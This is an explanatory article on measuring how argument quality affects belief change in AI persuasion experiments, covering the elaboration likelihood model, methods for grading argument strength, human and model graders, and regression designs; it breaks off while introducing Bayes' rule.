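# How belief change depends on argument quality in AI persuasion experiments

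## What these experiments measure

AI persuasion experiments test how much a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can change what people believe. Participants rate a claim, read a message from the model or hold a conversation with it, and rate the claim again. Most studies measure only the size of the change. Fewer also vary the quality of the model's arguments to test whether good ones change beliefs more than bad ones. This comparison helps show whether people weigh the reasons they are given or accept the conclusion largely regardless of them, which the size of the change alone can't show.

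Suppose researchers give two groups of people the same AI-written arguments, half strong and half weak. Everyone rates a claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading. People in Group A move 30 points toward the AI's position when the argument is strong and 6 points when it is weak. People in Group B move 18 points either way. Both groups move 18 points on average.

*Belief change* is a person's rating after the AI's message minus the rating before it, with the sign set so that movement toward the AI's position is positive. (If the AI argues against the claim, a fall from 70 to 60 is a belief change of +10.) *Total persuasion* is the average belief change over all the messages in a study. It is (30 + 6) / 2 = 18 points for Group A and (18 + 18) / 2 = 18 points for Group B. *Argument quality* is how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion. Researchers disagree about what makes an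 argument strong, so a study must state the standard it uses. The *quality slope* is the extra belief change associated with a strong argument rather than a weak one, or with one more unit of argument quality in studies that grade arguments more finely. Group A's slope is 30 − 6 = 24 points. Group B's is zero, which is called a *flat slope*.

The two groups have the same average because the average depends on the sum of the two figures, while the slope depends on their difference. Any pair of numbers that sums to 36 gives an average of 18 points, including 0 for strong arguments and 36 for weak ones, which would describe a group that only weak arguments could move. Total persuasion also depends on which arguments the researchers use. Group A would look more persuadable if they used only strong arguments (30 points to 18), and Group B would if they used only weak ones (18 points to 6). An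 experiment that uses whatever the model writes includes some mix of strong and weak arguments, and usually nobody has measured the proportions.

### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the usual kind. In it, 76,977 British adults had conversations with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants first rated, on a percentage scale, how far they agreed with written statements of a political opinion. They then exchanged two to ten turns with a model. In the treatment group, researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular stance, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect was the difference between the two groups' average second ratings. It was 8.34 percentage points when the only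 instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

That calculation can leave out the first ratings because participants are randomly assigned. The groups start with the same views on average, so a gap between their later ratings estimates the change the AI caused. Researchers still use the first ratings to make the estimate more precise and to determine which way each person would have to move to be persuaded.

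Some studies use a fixed text instead of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both, and a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. Studies also score attitude change differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. It divided each change in attitude by the standard deviation of the initial ratings, so its results are in standard deviations rather than points.

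People's ratings can change between the first and second time they are asked, even if nobody has argued with them, so these experiments use a control group to account for this. The problem is greatest when the AI always argues against the participant's starting view, as four commercial chatbots did in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), on the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. People who first give an extreme answer tend to drift toward the middle the second time, and in this design that drift looks like persuasion. A placebo group that watched an unrelated video drifts just as much, so comparing the two groups removes the drift from the result.

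The other effects a control group removes depend on what its members do. Having them watch a video doesn't control for the effect of talking to a chatbot. This mattered for *DeliberationBench* (2026) because half of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and AI chatbots, and a chat about anything might teach participants something relevant. Its control group therefore chatted with the model about travel. A travel chat, however, doesn't control for the effect of thinking about the issue. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations, had its control participants record a short statement of their own views, so that any remaining difference would come from the model and not from reflection alone.

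Drift in the control group affects total persuasion much more than the quality slope. If the control group drifts 2 points toward the AI's position, subtracting that drift lowers Group A's figures from 30 and 6 to 28 and 4, and its total persuasion from 18 to 16. Its slope is still 24, because drift that affects people shown strong and weak arguments equally cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other. The control group is still useful for showing whether the weak arguments persuaded anyone.

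Large studies sometimes report something that resembles a quality slope. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, which is a slope for quantity. People could be responding to how well the facts support the conclusion or simply to how many there are. Social psychologists faced the same ambiguity more than forty years ago, and they developed the design that varies argument quality to try to remove it.

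### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, persuasion experiments had produced many conflicting results. An expert source made a message more convincing in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made it less convincing in a few. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that such results depend on how much the audience is thinking. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out their theory in seven postulates. "Elaboration" means the extent to which a person thinks carefully about the information relevant to an issue, and the model covers what makes elaboration likely and what effects it has.

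Petty and Cacioppo argue that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot closely examine every message. Close examination requires both motivation (the issue matters to them) and ability (they have the knowledge, and enough time and quiet). When people have both, they compare the arguments with what they already know and judge them on their merits, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When either is missing, people may still change their minds by the peripheral route, relying on a cue such as an expert's name, an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and cues have less influence as people examine the arguments more closely.

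Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and checks each option against what she remembers of the subject. The other has not studied and relies on rules such as "*a* is seldom the right answer". Both read every question and may think quite hard, but only the first is thinking about the subject.

The link with argument quality follows from the model's postulate about relatively objective thinking, in which a person wants the truth and does not much mind what it turns out to be. More thinking of this kind makes it easier to see the merits of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, so strong arguments should persuade more and weak ones less. The model also allows for biased thinking, in which a person with a stake in the answer produces mainly objections or mainly supporting thoughts. Such a person could think at length and still reject good and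 bad arguments alike.

A further postulate is that changes made by the central route last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better. Persistence is therefore another possible sign of thought, besides the quality slope. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. That range is hard to interpret without a comparison group who changed their minds because of a cue alone.

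### The 1981 experiment

The experiment that most clearly set argument quality against a rival influence predates the full statement of the theory. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies and wanted recorded policy statements rated for broadcast quality. Each student heard one recording over headphones. In every recording, the same speaker argued for the same unwelcome conclusion, that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

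The researchers varied three things independently, which gave eight conditions.

- **Involvement.** Half the students read that any changes would come the following year, when the exam could affect them. The other half read that changes would come in ten years.
- **Source.** The report behind the recording came either from a class at a local high school or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.
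- **Argument quality.** The strong version offered statistics and other data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version leaned on quotation, opinion and anecdote; in one argument, a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length. The researchers chose the arguments by testing a larger pool, keeping as strong those that drew mostly favourable thoughts and as weak those that drew mostly counter-arguments. In a manipulation check, which tests whether the arguments meant to be strong and weak really differ in quality, students rated the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones 4.5.

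Students gave their opinion only after the recording, on two measures that the researchers converted to standard scores and averaged. A separate group of 18 students, surveyed about two years later, rated the proposal without hearing any message and averaged −0.18. With random assignment, the quality slope can be calculated without a first rating, as the difference in final ratings between students who heard strong arguments and students who heard weak ones.

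| Involvement | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Expert | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| High | Non-expert | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| Low | Expert | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Low | Non-expert | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two sources, the gap between strong and weak arguments was about 1.1 units for students who expected the exam to affect them and about 0.3 for those who did not. Source expertise showed the opposite pattern, with an expert source adding about 0.1 units in the first group and 0.7 in the second. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant (p < .02 for argument quality and p < .05 for expertise).

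When argument quality is ignored, the high-involvement students average 0.07 and the low-involvement students −0.03, which is almost no difference. This is a real example of the pattern in Groups A and B. Involvement changed what the students responded to, but anyone who measured only total persuasion would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

Under low involvement, strong arguments produced attitudes 0.3 more favourable than weak ones, but with roughly 18 students in each condition, this gap could have been due to chance. Under high involvement, weak arguments left students less favourable than the control group, who had heard nothing. Petty and colleagues treat this as a possible boomerang effect, although the difference was not statistically significant.

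### Why sensitivity to quality suggests thought

This interpretation depends on the messages being equally long. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken, highly involved people responded more to a message with six arguments than to one with two. Petty and colleagues pointed out that a listener can notice that a speaker has many arguments without considering any of them. Because both messages in this experiment had eight arguments, the number of arguments could not explain a difference in response. To respond differently to an argument about falling test scores than to one about a friend's career, students had to take in what the arguments said and consider whether they supported the exam.

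Students had four minutes to list the arguments they could recall. Those with low involvement recalled as many as those with high involvement, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement. The less involved students had evidently listened, but they seem not to have let the merits of the arguments decide their opinion.

Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, while those who heard weak ones rated them at 4.9. This difference is more than twice the one produced by naming the source as the "Carnegie Commission" rather than a "high-school class" (6.8 against 5.7). The effects of argument and source are therefore not fully separate. Strong arguments may have persuaded students partly by improving their opinion of the speaker, though students would still have had to notice first that the arguments were good.

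Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a review of the research for students, describes a broader criticism, that the theory is circular because experimenters seldom measure elaboration directly and tend to infer it from the very effect of argument quality it is supposed to explain. This criticism applies less to the 1981 study than to some others, because the researchers set involvement in advance and predicted its effect. But it is still an inference that students with a stake in the exam thought harder about it.

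Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson raised a different objection in 1999. The arguments in the classic experiments were long and complicated while the cues were short and simple, so the supposed two routes might be one process of reasoning applied to harder and easier evidence. This could well be right, but it would hardly weaken the quality slope as a measure, because they also hold that it takes effort to tell a good long argument from a bad one.

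### How well the pattern has held up

*Central and Peripheral Routes* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) found the same result using a magazine advertisement for an invented product. Attitudes depended on the quality of the claims among participants who expected to choose such a product soon, and on the fame of the endorser among the rest. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) pooled the experiments then available and found that people with a practical stake in the outcome were more persuaded by strong arguments than people without one. They were also less persuaded by weak arguments, but this effect was less consistent.

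*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* reports a conflicting result. A Bayesian account treats persuasion as the updating of probabilities on evidence. A source's reliability is part of that evidence, so it should still count when people think about the argument. Participants judged how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim, and the experimenters varied the quality of the argument, the reliability of the source and how much thought the character gave the argument. Argument quality and source reliability both affected the judgments, and the amount of thought changed neither effect. However, participants were judging someone else's belief and could read attentively even the arguments that the character supposedly skimmed. The study is therefore better evidence about how people think arguments ought to count than about what happens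 when their own attention lapses.

The broadest test is C. J. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis in *Human Communication Research*. It combined 134 effects from experiments that crossed strong and weak arguments with conditions favouring more or less thought. According to Simply Psychology, strong arguments had a larger advantage when people were processing by the central route, as the theory predicts. Ratings of how powerful the manipulations were did not reliably predict the size of the effect.

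Carpenter also found that the pattern was weaker in experiments that asked for a rating both before and after the message, as nearly all AI persuasion experiments do. One plausible reason is that people who have just given a rating are reluctant to move far from it. *The AI's Poker Face* tried to guard against this anchoring by measuring the main belief with a single question and mixing it with two decoy questions about social media and climate change. A modest slope in a before-and-after experiment with an AI may therefore be partly due to the first rating. The 1.1-unit gap from 1981 is probably too high a benchmark for such an experiment, because it came from students who had not been asked for their opinion beforehand.

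## Ways to decide which arguments are strong

Researchers have to sort arguments into strong and weak before they can calculate a quality slope. They do this by seeing how a test audience reacts, applying criteria from argumentation theory, checking whether the conclusion follows logically, or estimating how much more probable the reasons make the conclusion. The same argument can get different grades under different standards, so whether the slope is steep or flat may depend on the standard used.

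### Audience pretests

Many persuasion researchers still choose their arguments with a pretest, as Petty and colleagues did in 1981. They call an argument strong if people who think carefully about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if the thoughts are mostly unfavourable.

A pretest measures how persuasive an argument is to people who are paying attention. It works for any subject and requires no theory of what makes a reason good, but raters need enough time. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, had 121 people in the Netherlands judge short arguments for policies such as subsidising eco-friendly washing machines. When people rated the arguments at their own pace on an eight-item questionnaire, other participants tended to accept the conclusions of the arguments rated highly (r = 0.77). When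 people had about 12 seconds to press a key for "strong" or "weak", their judgments did not predict acceptance.

In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995), the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objects to defining argument quality by its effects. If "strong" means "produces favourable thoughts in people who think carefully", the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that strong arguments will persuade such people better can hardly fail. In an earlier book, O'Keefe compared confirming this prediction to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment didn't confirm it, the researchers could conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments, so the result would not count against the theory.

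This objection applies to only part of the 1981 result. The definition almost guaranteed that students with a stake in the exam would respond better to the strong arguments. It did not guarantee that students without a stake would respond less to the same arguments, and that difference was the evidence about thinking. However, the pretest cannot show that the students with a stake were responding to good reasons. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that a pretest shows that some group found an argument convincing, but not whether they were right to. If the pretest group liked an argument for its vivid story, a later audience could produce a steep slope by liking the same story.

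Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, had participants judge how likely and how desirable the consequences described in Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments were. They call the likelihood "argument strength" and the desirability "argument valence". The supposedly strong and weak arguments differed only in desirability. One strong argument was that graduates would get higher starting salaries, while one weak argument was that the exam would make students more anxious. A student can prefer the salary argument without considering whether the evidence for either consequence is any good.

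Some "weak" arguments give the audience no reason to accept the conclusion. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined weak arguments from actual studies and found that some described consequences the audience would not care about or would dislike, which made them counterarguments in practice. This may help explain why the weak arguments in 1981 left involved students slightly less favourable than students who had heard nothing. Using such arguments also inflates the quality slope, because the experiment then partly compares reasons for the proposal with reasons against it.

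### Criteria from argumentation theory

O'Keefe's remedy is to judge arguments by a standard that doesn't depend on how audiences react. Argumentation theorists have catalogued more than 60 common types of everyday argument, called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each. An argument is strong to the extent that these questions have good answers. For an appeal to an expert, the philosopher Douglas Walton's list includes whether the claim falls within the expert's field, whether the person is a real expert or merely a celebrity, what other experts think, and whether the expert can cite evidence.

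*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) applied this method to 18 of the exam arguments. One of the strong arguments was that average grades rose by 31% at Duke University after it introduced the exam, and by only 8% at comparable universities without one. Two judges analysed each argument and answered the critical questions for it. Even the Duke argument did not rule out explanations for the rise other than harder work. Overall, 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments and only 3% against the strong ones. O'Keefe had expected this result after noticing that the strong arguments also looked better by ordinary standards.

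The judges found that the strong arguments were better on likelihood as well as desirability, so Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently missed real weaknesses in the weak ones. The 2002 study therefore tested whether such weaknesses affect persuasion when desirability stays the same. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read either strong or weak evidence for the same three benefits of a proposed oral exam. In the weak version, for example, grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but that university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.

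The strong and weak versions produced no significant difference in attitudes, even among students who might have to take the exam. The experiment was too small for this to mean much. If the true correlation between quality and attitude were about 0.2, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. The students' listed thoughts are harder to dismiss, because only 2 out of 302 mentioned the flaws. In a further experiment, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied likelihood and desirability separately and found that more desirable consequences made a text more persuasive.

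A larger experiment, published in 2024, applied normative criteria to 237 American and 231 British participants. The researchers chose claims that people in a pretest had rated as neither probable nor improbable, such as the claim that computer games improve people's sense of direction. Some participants saw a claim with no evidence, while others saw it with one of four kinds:

- **Strong statistics:** a study of 314 people in which 78% benefited.
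- **Weak statistics:** a study of 46 people in which 35% benefited.
- **Strong expert evidence:** a professor of game research who endorsed the claim.
- **Weak expert evidence:** a professor of linguistics who endorsed it.

Participants rated each claim on a five-point scale from very improbable to very probable, and the researchers subtracted from each rating the average for the same claim without evidence. Strong evidence raised ratings by 0.32 points and weak evidence by 0.15, so the quality slope was 0.17 points. Quality accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.05).

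The slope differed between the two countries (p = .009, η² = 0.01). In Britain it was clear (η² = 0.10) and was larger for statistics (0.12) than for experts (0.02). In America the difference between strong and weak evidence was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = .08). Americans also saw less difference in expertise between the relevant and irrelevant professors (0.9 points on a five-point scale, against 1.3 in Britain). This smaller difference might explain a weaker response to the experts, but not to the statistics.

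When the researchers pooled their results with those of similar experiments, they found an average correlation of 0.20 between quality and acceptance (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.25), from 26 comparisons and 5,052 participants. O'Keefe's circularity objection does not apply to this figure, since nobody chose the arguments for their effects. The figure is good evidence that people respond to argument quality, though modestly. The response may be modest partly because the weak versions were not very weak. Some participants may have reasonably given weight to a linguistics professor's opinion, since a professor is educated and has a reputation to lose.

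People can also notice that an argument is better without becoming more willing to accept its conclusion, so if acceptance doesn't rise with argument quality, that doesn't by itself show that people missed the difference. Hornikx and colleagues varied how desirable a policy's consequences were and how good the evidence was that they would occur. Better evidence raised the arguments' rated strength from 3.95 to 4.27 out of 7, and more desirable consequences raised it from 4.00 to 4.22. Acceptance of the policies stayed between 4.80 and 4.92 in every version.

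Critical questions are similar to standards that laypeople already use. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed laypeople about why they thought one argument stronger than another and found that they used general criteria from informal logic. The main weakness of critical questions is that they produce a list of good and bad answers with no rule for combining them. For example, an argument that cites a biased expert in the right field and one that cites an impartial expert in the wrong field each fail one question, and the method gives no way to tell which argument is weaker.

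### Validity, soundness and fallacies

Logic offers a stricter test. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. A *fallacy* is a type of argument that looks convincing but gives little or no support to its conclusion.

An audience pretest could easily mistake a believable conclusion for a strong argument. Suppose that no healthy people are unhappy and that some astronauts are unhappy. It follows that some astronauts are not healthy, which is surprising, but not that some healthy people are not astronauts, which is obviously true. Hornikx and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to answer quickly accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

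Validity does not depend on the subject or on anyone's opinion of the conclusion, which makes it an attractive test. But it has no degrees, and nearly every argument people use in daily life is invalid. "No clinical trial has found side effects, so this drug is safe" is invalid because the trials could have missed something. It is invalid whether the drug has passed one careless trial or fifty thorough ones, although the fifty trials give a better reason to take it. An argument can also be valid, and even sound, without giving anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. "Ghosts exist, therefore ghosts exist" is valid, and if there are ghosts it is also sound.

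Lists of fallacies have a similar problem. The drug argument has the same form as "nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they do", which textbooks use to illustrate the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. Such lists often include relying on authority too, yet it is sensible to believe a doctor about medicine. Hahn concludes that the content of these arguments makes them good or bad, so they can't be judged by form alone.

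The philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to get beyond formal logic by dividing an argument into parts, including a claim, data that support it, and a "warrant" that links the two. This helps in working out what an argument is, but Hahn shows that a nonsense argument can have every part, so counting the parts doesn't measure how well they support the claim.

### Likelihood ratios

Hahn and the psychologist Mike Oaksford proposed a standard in 2007 that allows for degrees of support. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false:

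P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it provides no support. A ratio further above 1 means a stronger argument, and a ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against the claim.

The statement "no trial has found side effects" can be a strong argument that a drug is safe, a weak one or no argument at all, depending on what trials have been run. Suppose a trial of a safe drug would find no side effects 95% of the time. A large, careful trial might miss an unsafe drug's side effects only 5% of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A small, careless trial might miss them 76% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 0.95 / 0.76 = 1.25. If nobody has run a trial, the statement is true whether or not the drug is safe, so the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1.

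The same calculation separates good appeals to authority from bad ones. If a doctor would rarely recommend a drug that did not work, the recommendation has a high ratio. If a powerful official would praise the drug whether or not it worked, the praise has a ratio of 1. Evidence doesn't need to cause what it indicates. A child's shoe size is evidence of reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better.

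Hahn also gives reasons to accept this standard, which agreement among judges alone could not provide. People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Following those laws, and using the likelihood ratio to decide how far to revise a belief, also provably minimises the inaccuracy of a person's beliefs, as measured by the squared error that meteorologists use to score forecasts.

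The probabilities are hard to estimate. Drug trials have known error rates, but most political arguments don't, and two careful people may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same evidence. The ratio also depends on what a person already knows, since the value of an expert's opinion depends on how reliable the expert is. So the standard makes a disagreement about quality more precise without always resolving it. Critical questions can help by directing attention to the facts that would change the probabilities.

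### Why a true conclusion is not enough

Some AI experiments compare how well a model persuades people of true and false claims instead of grading the arguments. This is convenient, but a claim's truth is only a proxy for the quality of the argument, even though true claims tend to have better evidence.

Suppose someone who knows almost nothing about France or Turkey hears two arguments: "Paris is the largest city in France, so it is probably the capital" and "Istanbul is the largest city in Turkey, so it is probably the capital". A country's largest city is often its capital, so both arguments give that person some reason to believe their conclusions. The reason is equally strong in both cases, even though the first conclusion is true and the second is false (Turkey's capital is Ankara). "Paris is the capital of France because its name begins with P" has a true conclusion but gives almost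 no reason to believe it.

A study that measured argument quality by truth would put the Paris and Istanbul arguments in different categories and the two Paris arguments in the same one. It also couldn't rate arguments about questions whose answers nobody knows. Hahn points out that people need to judge arguments before they have decided whether the claim is true, since that is usually why they want an argument.

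### Two arguments for the same claim

The standards most clearly give different results when applied to a philosophical claim. The following two arguments both conclude that nobody ever deliberately acts out of altruism, and they have the same word count and tone.

> **Pleasure argument:** When people act deliberately, they act only for their own pleasure. An act done only for one's own pleasure is done only for one's own interests, and an act done only for one's own interests is not altruistic. So no deliberate act is altruistic.

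> The **values argument** is that no deliberate act is altruistic. People act deliberately only for things they value. An act done only for things one values is done only for one's own interests, and such an act is not altruistic.

The values argument contains a hidden *equivocation*, because "interests" changes meaning partway through and no single meaning makes all the premises true. In the opening sentence, "one's own interests" has to mean one's own benefit, or the sentence is false. Later it has to mean whatever one cares about. A woman who gives away her savings because she values other people's lives is acting on her interests in the second sense but not the first.

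| Standard | Pleasure argument | Values argument |
|---|---|---|
| Audience pretest | Unknown until someone runs it | Unknown until someone runs it, but could score higher |
| Critical questions | Consistent terms; doubtful premise about motives | Plausible premise about motives; shifting key term |
| Logic | Valid, but sound only if people act solely for pleasure | Fallacious, because of the equivocation |
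| Likelihood ratio | Unlimited if the reader grants the premises; near 1 if an AI merely asserts them | About 1 |

The values argument could do better in a pretest because most people would agree with its premise that people act for things they value. People can quickly think of objections to the claim that people act only for pleasure, such as the soldier who dies to save others. An audience might therefore have more unfavourable thoughts about the pleasure argument, which is valid, than about the values argument, which is fallacious.

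The likelihood ratio for the pleasure argument depends on what counts as the evidence. If the evidence is that the premises are true, the ratio has no upper limit. People who act only for pleasure can't be altruists, so the probability that the premises are all true in a world with altruists, which is the bottom of the ratio, is zero. But a reader who has only an AI's word for the premise should consider how likely the AI would be to write it if it were false. A model instructed to argue against altruism would probably write it either way, which puts the ratio close to 1. For the values argument, the ratio is about 1 even if the reader accepts the premise about motives, because altruists also act for things they value.

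An experimenter who used this pair might call the pleasure argument strong because it is valid, and then find a flat slope because readers reasonably rejected its premise. A study that grades arguments by validity therefore needs premises that its participants will accept.

### Who can do the grading

Someone still has to notice the equivocation, answer the critical questions or estimate the probabilities, and qualified people often disagree. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) showed two law graduates 180 pairs of AI-written legal arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from coin flips. Cohen's kappa was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement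 than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This test was unusually hard because appeal judges had themselves disagreed on the cases, and capable language models had written all the arguments, so many pairs may have differed little in quality. The graduates were also predicting persuasion rather than grading support, so the problem with audience pretests applies here too. Still, graders face much the same difficulty in the many AI persuasion studies that use model-written arguments without deliberate flaws.

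Graders agree much more when they have specific questions and some practice. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators assess 51 debates, either between a person and a language model or between two models. The annotators judged whether each argument's reasons were consistent, relevant and supportive of its conclusion, using definitions that the researchers had revised after a trial round. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.86 on such questions but 0.41 when they chose the winner of a whole debate.

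Graders can also agree because they share opinions. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which people's existing beliefs about a political topic affected the grades they gave arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. A panel whose members all hold the same view might agree closely and still be wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting graders from both sides of an issue.

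Language models cost less than human graders and predict fairly well which arguments most people will find persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on generating text with language models, two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, while a model matched the majority choice 72% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote evens out individual differences. In a fairer test, the researchers left out one person at a time and measured how often that person and the model each agreed with everyone else. The model agreed at least as often as the person did in 84% of comparisons. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an audience pretest, though it has the same main flaw.

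The results are weaker when models apply the criteria. De Wynter and Yuan asked four models the same questions as their human annotators. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question, and GPT-4o did best on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant. On average, the models awarded the debate to the player with the higher total score 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators. All four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1) are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so current models may do considerably better.

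Using several models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models ranked the different set-ups consistently with one another but not with the annotators. If models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suttle and Lillis found a similar gap. Their model judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither law graduate did.

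*BriefMe* (2025), which tested models on tasks involved in writing legal briefs, had a more favourable result. Reviewers rated the quality of the scores that a model judge and human assessors had given to legal writing. For summaries of arguments, the model's scores received an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, while the human assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For argument completions, the model averaged 4.9 and the assessors between 3.1 and 4.3. The study was small, and the model justified each score in writing, which may have made its grades more appealing. Still, the results show that when a model and a human grader disagree, the model is not always wrong.

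Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by adding a known flaw to one argument, as with the equivocation above. They know which argument has the flaw without relying on a grader's general impression. They still need a manipulation check by people or models who don't know which version is which, because adding a flaw can easily make an argument longer, vaguer or less confident as well.

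## How the slope is calculated

With one group reading strong arguments and another reading weak ones, the quality slope is a simple subtraction. Most studies use a regression instead, because some people are easier to move than others and two arguments of the same quality can differ in how much they persuade. The regression divides each belief change into parts:

> belief change = intercept + slope × quality + text features + person effect + argument effect + error

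Group A in the opening example moved 30 points for strong arguments and 6 for weak ones. If researchers code strong arguments as +0.5 and weak ones as −0.5, the *intercept* is the belief change halfway between the two, 18 points, and the *slope* is 24. A strong argument adds 24 × 0.5 = 12 points to the intercept, which makes 30, and a weak one subtracts 12, which leaves 6. (Coding them as 1 and 0 would give the same slope, but the intercept would be 6, the effect of a weak argument.)

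*Text features* are measured properties of the message other than quality, such as its length, and each has its own coefficient. The *person effect* is how much more or less someone's belief changes than the average participant's, whatever they read. The *argument effect* is how much more or less an argument changes readers' beliefs in general than its quality and measured features predict. *Error* covers everything else, including accidentally choosing the wrong point on the rating scale.

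Suppose each extra word adds 0.02 points. A strong argument is 50 words longer than average, but it contains a dull example that lowers its effect by 3 points. Its reader is 5 points easier to move than average, and random variation lowers the change by another 2. The reader's belief change is 18 + 12 + 1 + 5 − 3 − 2 = 31 points.

*ARGUS* (2026) applies a regression of this kind to 963,253 comments from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. It tests whether comments that tell more of a story earn more deltas. The regression controls for length and includes separate effects for the commenter and the original poster.

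Leaving a text feature out of the calculation can distort the slope. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) found that storytelling and hedging were associated with lower quality scores in one collection of arguments, but with more persuasion in a collection from ChangeMyView. If the weak arguments in an experiment tell more stories, the stories may make up for some of their weakness and make the slope look flatter than it would if only quality differed. Differences in length and tone can also distort the slope.

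### Choosing a scale and a design

A two-level contrast suits experiments in which researchers write a strong and a weak version of each argument. They can assign the versions at random, and they don't need to assume anything about how belief change varies between the two levels. But the slope depends on how weak the weak version is, which makes it hard to compare across experiments.

When arguments are graded on a scale, the slope is the belief change per point of quality. If graders score arguments from 0 to 100 and each point of quality adds 0.4 points of belief change, going from a score of 20 to 80 adds 0.4 × 60 = 24 points. Researchers usually fit a straight line, which would describe people badly if they rejected every argument below some minimum standard and treated all the others alike. Studies with graded scores also tend to use whatever arguments a model happens to write instead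 of assigning quality at random, so something else that varies with quality could produce the slope.

Researchers must also decide how many arguments each person reads. If each person reads only one, the measured difference in belief change between strong and weak arguments includes any differences between the people who read them. These differences cancel out if everyone reads some of each. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend this design where feasible because it has more *statistical power*, the probability of detecting a real effect. But one argument can affect the response to the next. A weak argument may look worse after a strong one, and participants may guess what the study is about. Using a different claim for each argument and randomizing the order reduces these problems.

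In a conversation study, the AI writes a new text for each participant, so the regression can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the participant. A large belief change could come from an unusually persuasive conversation or an unusually persuadable participant. The advantage of this design is that it samples as many arguments as participants.

### How an ideal reasoner would respond

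It's hard to say whether a slope of 4 points is too flat without knowing how steep it should be. The likelihood ratio provides a benchmark through Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are a person's odds before the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

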